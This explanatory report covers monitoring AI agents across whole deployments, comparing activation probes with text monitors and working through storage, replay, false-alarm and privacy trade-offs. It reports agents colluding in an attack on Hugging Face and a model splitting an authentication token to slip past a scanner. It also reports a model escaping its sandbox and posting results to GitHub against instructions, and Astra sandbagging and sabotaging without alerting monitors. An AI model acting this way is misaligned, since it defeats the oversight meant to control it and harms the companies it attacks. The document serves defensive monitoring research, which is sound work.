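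Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's statement came eight days after the end of the period it later examined, 7 to 13 July. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports, but it could not identify the model from them.

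*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the later outside investigation. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI examining how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so a transcript could not be assumed to be genuine.

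These accounts are based on transcripts, messages and system records. They describe no use of internal monitoring to detect the attack or identify its source, so they don't show whether a probe would have flagged the attack sooner.

OpenAI ran the models, so unlike Hugging Face, it could in principle have read every agent's activations. But a general probe for hacking would have been nearly useless, because hacking was the assigned task and harmless agents would have set it off too. A useful probe would have had to distinguish an attack on a practice target from an attack on a real company. A monitor that looked for agents unlike the majority could also have failed, since more than half of the agents joined in.

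The first warning signs may have been easier to find in ordinary records. OpenAI's technical report describes agents communicating in unexpected ways as early as May, two months before the attack. Setting an alarm for any contact between supposedly isolated agents would not have required judging their intentions.

The incident could still provide data for probes. About 500 agents did not join the attack, and some of them may have read the same messages as the agents that joined. Comparing the two groups would resemble Mohsin and Rahman's free-choice experiment, but without an instruction to collude. If OpenAI kept the weights and the full contexts, researchers could recompute the activations and test whether they predicted which agents would join. They would have to exclude the spoofed transcripts, because rerunning a model on a false record produces activations that the original agent never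 had.

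## What monitoring a whole deployment would require

Any provider that wants to detect harm spread over many runs has to decide what to keep before anything goes wrong. The mechanisms described so far lead to five requirements:

1. The provider can read the activations of every instance involved.
2. It keeps a record that outlives each context. Otherwise the first payroll total may be gone by the time the second question arrives.
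3. Every entry in the record has identifiers for the account, the run, the step and any orchestrator that started the run. These don't connect accounts that one person keeps apart.
4. The provider sets its thresholds on honest traffic and resets them when the model or the task changes.
5. A person or a program can stop the model before the step that completes the harm.

### Storage

Suppose a provider's models process a trillion tokens a day and compute 5,120 activation values per token in each layer, as Qwen3-32B does. At two bytes per value, one layer takes

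10¹² × 5,120 × 2 bytes ≈ 10 petabytes a day

A petabyte is 1,000 terabytes. The table compares this with other records the provider could keep, assuming the model has 64 layers and an average step is 500 tokens long.

| Record | Terabytes per day |
|---|---|
| Every layer, every token | 655,000 |
| One layer, every token | 10,000 |
| One layer, last token of each step | 20 |
| The text, at four bytes per token | 4 |
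| One two-byte probe score per token | 2 |
| A summary of 50 two-byte numbers per step | 0.2 |

Storing one layer's activations for 90 days would take about 920 petabytes, compared with 0.36 petabytes for the text. Probe scores take even less space, and they are enough to compute a mean, a maximum or a CUSUM. But a developer can't use old scores to test a new probe, and in the exclusive-or example harm scores contain none of the evidence. A 50-number summary can preserve more, but the provider has to choose how to compress the activations before it knows which harms to look for.

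Live monitors can keep much less. Between tokens, the system of Cunningham and colleagues stores a single number, a moving average of the probe's scores:

mₜ = α·sₜ + (1 − α)·mₜ₋₁

sₜ is the score at token t, and α sets how quickly old scores fade. Kramár and colleagues used α = 0.5 when they tested probes of this type, so a score loses half its weight with each new token and after ten tokens counts about a thousandth as much as the newest one. The average smooths out isolated spikes but doesn't add up evidence over a long run. To do that, the provider would also need a running total such as CUSUM, which likewise requires storing only one number per run.

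### Replaying the text

A provider can store the text and recompute the activations later by running it through the same weights. For a model with N parameters, a pass over one token takes about 2N arithmetic operations. With 32 billion parameters, a trillion tokens take

2 × (32 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 6.4 × 10²² operations

If one chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, replaying a full day of traffic would take about 1,850 chips running for a day. Replaying only the 1% of traffic that a low-compute probe scores as most suspicious would take about 19 chips.

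By the same estimate, replaying a run of 100,000 tokens takes 16 seconds on one chip. The real figure could be two or three times higher, because the estimate leaves out the part of attention's computation that grows with context length. Replay is still much faster than the original run, since the model can process a finished text all at once but has to generate new text one token at a time.

To recompute a model's activations, the provider must keep every version of the weights it has served. It also needs the exact context of each forward pass, including the operator's instructions, the tool results and any summary that replaced earlier text. The recomputed activations may still differ slightly from the originals because rounding can vary between chips.

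Running the agent again is less reliable than replaying stored text, which doesn't require the model to choose its actions again. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI returned a model to situations where it had previously misbehaved. OpenAI warns that the model would not necessarily repeat its actions, because its choices are partly random and the reconstructed environments were imperfect.

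Replay also lets the provider add a question at the end. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) compares prompting a model with probing its activations, and recommends combining the two when extra computing power is available. In the payroll example, the provider could replay the conversation, ask what someone could learn from the two totals together, and probe the activations after the question. The model might then compute a difference that it had no reason to compute before. It might also give the answer in words, which would make the probe unnecessary. None of the studies discussed here tested this on a split harm.

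### False alarms when harm is rare

If one run in 100,000 is harmful, a million runs include ten harmful ones. A monitor with 86% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, about as good as Mohsin and Rahman's strongest collusion probe, flags eight or nine of them along with 10,000 harmless runs. If π is the share of runs that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = r·π / (r·π + f·(1 − π))

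In this case, about one alarm in 1,160 is correct. For a second monitor with 70% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, about one alarm in 144 is correct. If checking an alarm takes ten minutes, reviewers spend about 190 hours on each harmful run they find with the first monitor and 24 hours with the second.

For one alarm in ten to be correct at 86% recall, the false-alarm rate has to be below about 0.008%. Guaranteeing a rate that low with 95% confidence requires nearly 39,000 harmless runs, according to the calibration formula that Sadhuka and colleagues use.

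A second monitor can remove many false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it reviews everything the 86% monitor flags and confirms 90% of the harmful runs and 1% of the harmless ones. About one in 14 confirmed alarms would then be correct. The improvement is smaller if both monitors wrongly flag the same harmless runs.

Snowflake, a data-platform company, has published results from its own detector, which reads the text of whole agent sessions. These are a vendor's figures, based on internal data. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions and confirmed 21 of them, or one in 29. Another 28 were candidates or needed more context, which would raise the share to one in 12 if all were real. The remaining 561 were authorised engineering and security work.

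Snowflake's detector may not be more accurate, even though one in 29 is much better than one in 144. The company doesn't report how many sessions it screened or how many harmful ones it missed, and harmful sessions may be far more common in its data than one in 100,000. Snowflake also warns against treating the figures as a measure of accuracy in production.

Combining alarms from the same account can greatly reduce reviewers' workload. Suppose every account has ten runs and one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker. A weak monitor flags 30% of an attacker's runs and 1% of everyone else's. If one alarm triggers a review, about one in 9,800 reviewed accounts belongs to an attacker. If a review requires three alarms, about one in 19 does, and the rule still catches 62% of attackers.

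This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, but some honest people set off alarms repeatedly. If one account in 1,000 belongs to a security professional and the monitor flags 20% of that person's runs, only about one reviewed account in 72 belongs to an attacker, and about three-quarters of the false alarms come from the professionals. Snowflake's 561 authorised sessions suggest this is a real problem, and a provider may need to know who is allowed to do security work.

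A provider can measure its false-alarm rate on live traffic because nearly all of it is harmless. Recall is harder to measure because harmful runs are so rare. If 10 of a million daily runs are harmful and the monitor has 86% recall, it misses an average of 1.4 a day. Reviewers who check a random 0.1% of unflagged runs, about 1,000 a day, would find a missed one about once every two years. Providers therefore have to estimate recall mainly from attacks they stage themselves, which may not resemble real ones.

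### What developers run

Google and Anthropic both describe systems in which a probe does the first check and a language model reviews the uncertain cases. The probes that Kramár and colleagues tested read users' prompts for signs of cyber misuse. Their combined system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and sends anything in between to a language model. One version did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash used alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Their findings informed the probes Google deployed, but the researchers caution that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

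Anthropic's probe for Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues report a shadow deployment from December 2025 to January 2026, in which the system judged live traffic, usually a way to test a system without affecting what users receive. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05%. In a separate test, people spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the system and found one serious weakness, but no method that worked on all eight target questions.

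OpenAI also uses probes, which it calls activation classifiers. It added them to its defences against cyber abuse with GPT-5.6, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a separate system for monitoring its own models during training and testing. In this system, activation classifiers run at every token the model writes and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which read the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since August it has also required monitoring whenever it runs its Astra model with tools.

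According to the July account, OpenAI had already built a monitor for whole trajectories after a long-running model evaded its controls. In one case, a scanner blocked an action because it contained an authentication token, which gives a program access to a system. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never received the complete token. OpenAI paused access to the model and added the trajectory monitor, which can pause a session.

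In a test on a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI gives no recall or false-alarm rate. Its description doesn't mention activations, and monitoring didn't need them in this case because the model said in its comments and reasoning that it was trying to get around the scanner.

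OpenAI also combines some evidence from separate conversations. It says that it improved how GPT-6 Astra's safeguards handle context across conversations, and that its monitors read more context for high-risk users. In connection with tests on self-harm and violence, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard called "safety context", which combines safety signals from different conversations. It does not specify whether these signals include probe scores.

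Developers combine evidence over time, but mostly from text. Anthropic's moving average combines probe scores over nearby tokens. In OpenAI's system for its own agents, activations trigger the review, and investigators that read the text connect the steps. None of these descriptions includes a method for combining activations from separate conversations or accounts.

This division of labour is weak against split harms. If the first check scores tokens separately and flags only 40% of split tasks, even a perfect second check can catch no more than 40% of them. Keeping a running total in the first check could help. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions universal monitoring of full trajectories for Astra inside the company, which may avoid the problem, but it doesn't explain how closely the system examines runs that trigger no alarm.

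### Activations compared with text

Probes use far less computation than separate monitoring models. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters takes about eight billion, some 20,000 times as many. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions* (2025) reports that a probe performed about as well as medium-sized language models while using roughly a millionth of the computation. OpenAI estimates that its multistage monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. The investigators probably account for most of this, since the probes use so little.

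Monitoring an agent by reading its text takes more compute as the run gets longer. If an agent takes 100 steps of 500 tokens each, and a language model rereads everything after every step, the monitor reads about 2.5 million tokens to check a run of 50,000. The monitor can avoid most of this rereading by keeping its own key-value cache, but the provider then has to keep that cache available for the whole run. A probe doesn't need a second model to read the text, because it uses activations the agent's model already computes during the run.

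Text monitoring covers more systems than probes do because it works on any model that leaves a transcript, so an investigator can use it on logs from several companies. A probe needs access to the activations and has to be trained separately for each model. Language models also handle unfamiliar inputs better, according to Kramár and colleagues, who found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. A language model can explain which steps look suspicious, whereas a probe gives a reviewer only a number.

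The main argument for monitoring agents from the inside is that their words may not reveal what they are doing. A model can leave the real reason for an action out of its written reasoning, or write reasoning that nobody can follow. The activations may contain information about a risky action before the model writes the command. A company that runs open-weight agents can check the activations itself, while users of closed models have to rely on the provider to do so.

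Tests of Astra make this argument more urgent. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the company's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and overall Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

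In a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI warns that if the trend continues, it would soon be much less confident that its current monitoring systems could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is investigating alternatives, including activation-based methods. The warning is a good reason to develop internal monitoring, but it doesn't show that a probe would have caught the behaviour that the other monitors missed.

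Probes may have less of a timing advantage than this argument suggests. A provider can hold a command until a language model has read it, so a text monitor can also prevent an action. The probe's advantage is that it adds almost no delay and can run at every token.

The best evidence supports using probes and text classifiers together. Cunningham and colleagues tested them on about 7,000 exchanges from attempts to break Anthropic's safeguards. They found that a probe combined with a small text classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone, and did better than two text classifiers together. The probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe apparently used some different information. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, and the test covered single exchanges, not tasks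 split across several contexts.

### Responding in time

A probe can stop a reply between two tokens, but people take much longer to respond. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes when its monitoring detects something concerning in its own training and testing. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the two periods run one after the other, the model could have up to an hour to act.

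Reviewing an interaction after it ends can help find patterns and improve later models, but it can't stop that interaction. Blockchain News, a secondary source, describes an OpenAI system of this kind that reviewed agents' interactions within 30 minutes of completion and covered more than 99.9% of traffic.

An hour is short compared with the days the Hugging Face attack lasted, but it may still be too long. OpenAI reports that its long-running model took an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. The model then published its results on GitHub, although the user had told it to post them only on Slack. In the payroll example, the monitor has only a few seconds before the second answer goes out.

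Providers can close this gap by letting a program take reversible steps before anyone reviews the case, such as holding one command, delaying an answer or pausing the run. If Astra's monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action, whereas a task run through the API stops instead. Asking the user makes sense when the agent has exceeded its instructions, but someone else has to decide if the user is the attacker.

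Stopping runs too readily also has a downside. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated stopping programming agents early to save computing power, and found that it helped only when the monitor's AUROC within a task reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93, far above the near-chance results of early monitors. Preventing serious harm may justify more interruptions than saving computing power does, but the result is a good reason to pause a run for review instead of ending it when the signal is weak.

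### Privacy and linked records

A record that links requests can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. To detect the payroll leak from text, the provider might store both totals under the same employee's name. Anyone who can read that record can subtract one total from the other and learn the colleague's salary. Storing activations instead doesn't remove the risk, because a probe might recover facts about the text from them. Risk scores reveal less about the conversation, but a list of scores for a named person is still sensitive, especially if most alarms are false.

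Separating identities from content can limit the damage. Snowflake replaces identifying details with aliases that last for one session and removes sensitive data before its detector reads the text. If a final check finds sensitive data, the system rejects the session. Authorised reviewers can still see the real identity, and they have to give a reason for every decision. The company treats an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as a conclusion about a person.

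Aliases that last for one session also prevent the detector from connecting sessions. A provider could give each account an alias and change it every month, but the monitor would then lose track of an attack that continued into the next month. Longer-lasting aliases let the monitor detect more but also expose more of each person's history. One compromise is to store aliases and scores together, keep the text and real names in separate systems, and let reviewers combine them only after an alarm. This protects people from casual access but not from a provider that misuses its own records.

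The organisation that holds the activations may also lack the information needed to judge an alarm. A model provider can detect that an agent is testing a company's defences, but the company knows whether it hired someone to do that. The provider could alert the company, which could then check its own authorisations without giving the provider a list of every employee's duties. This fails if the customer receiving the alert is responsible for the attack, so the provider would still need its own reviewers for serious cases.

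Providers would have to share some records to detect a task split between them, but a central store of everyone's linked conversations would be a tempting target for thieves and governments. Sharing only the identifiers of confirmed attackers would expose far fewer people. But it wouldn't reveal a new attack in which each provider holds one innocent-looking part, because no provider would have confirmed an attacker to report.
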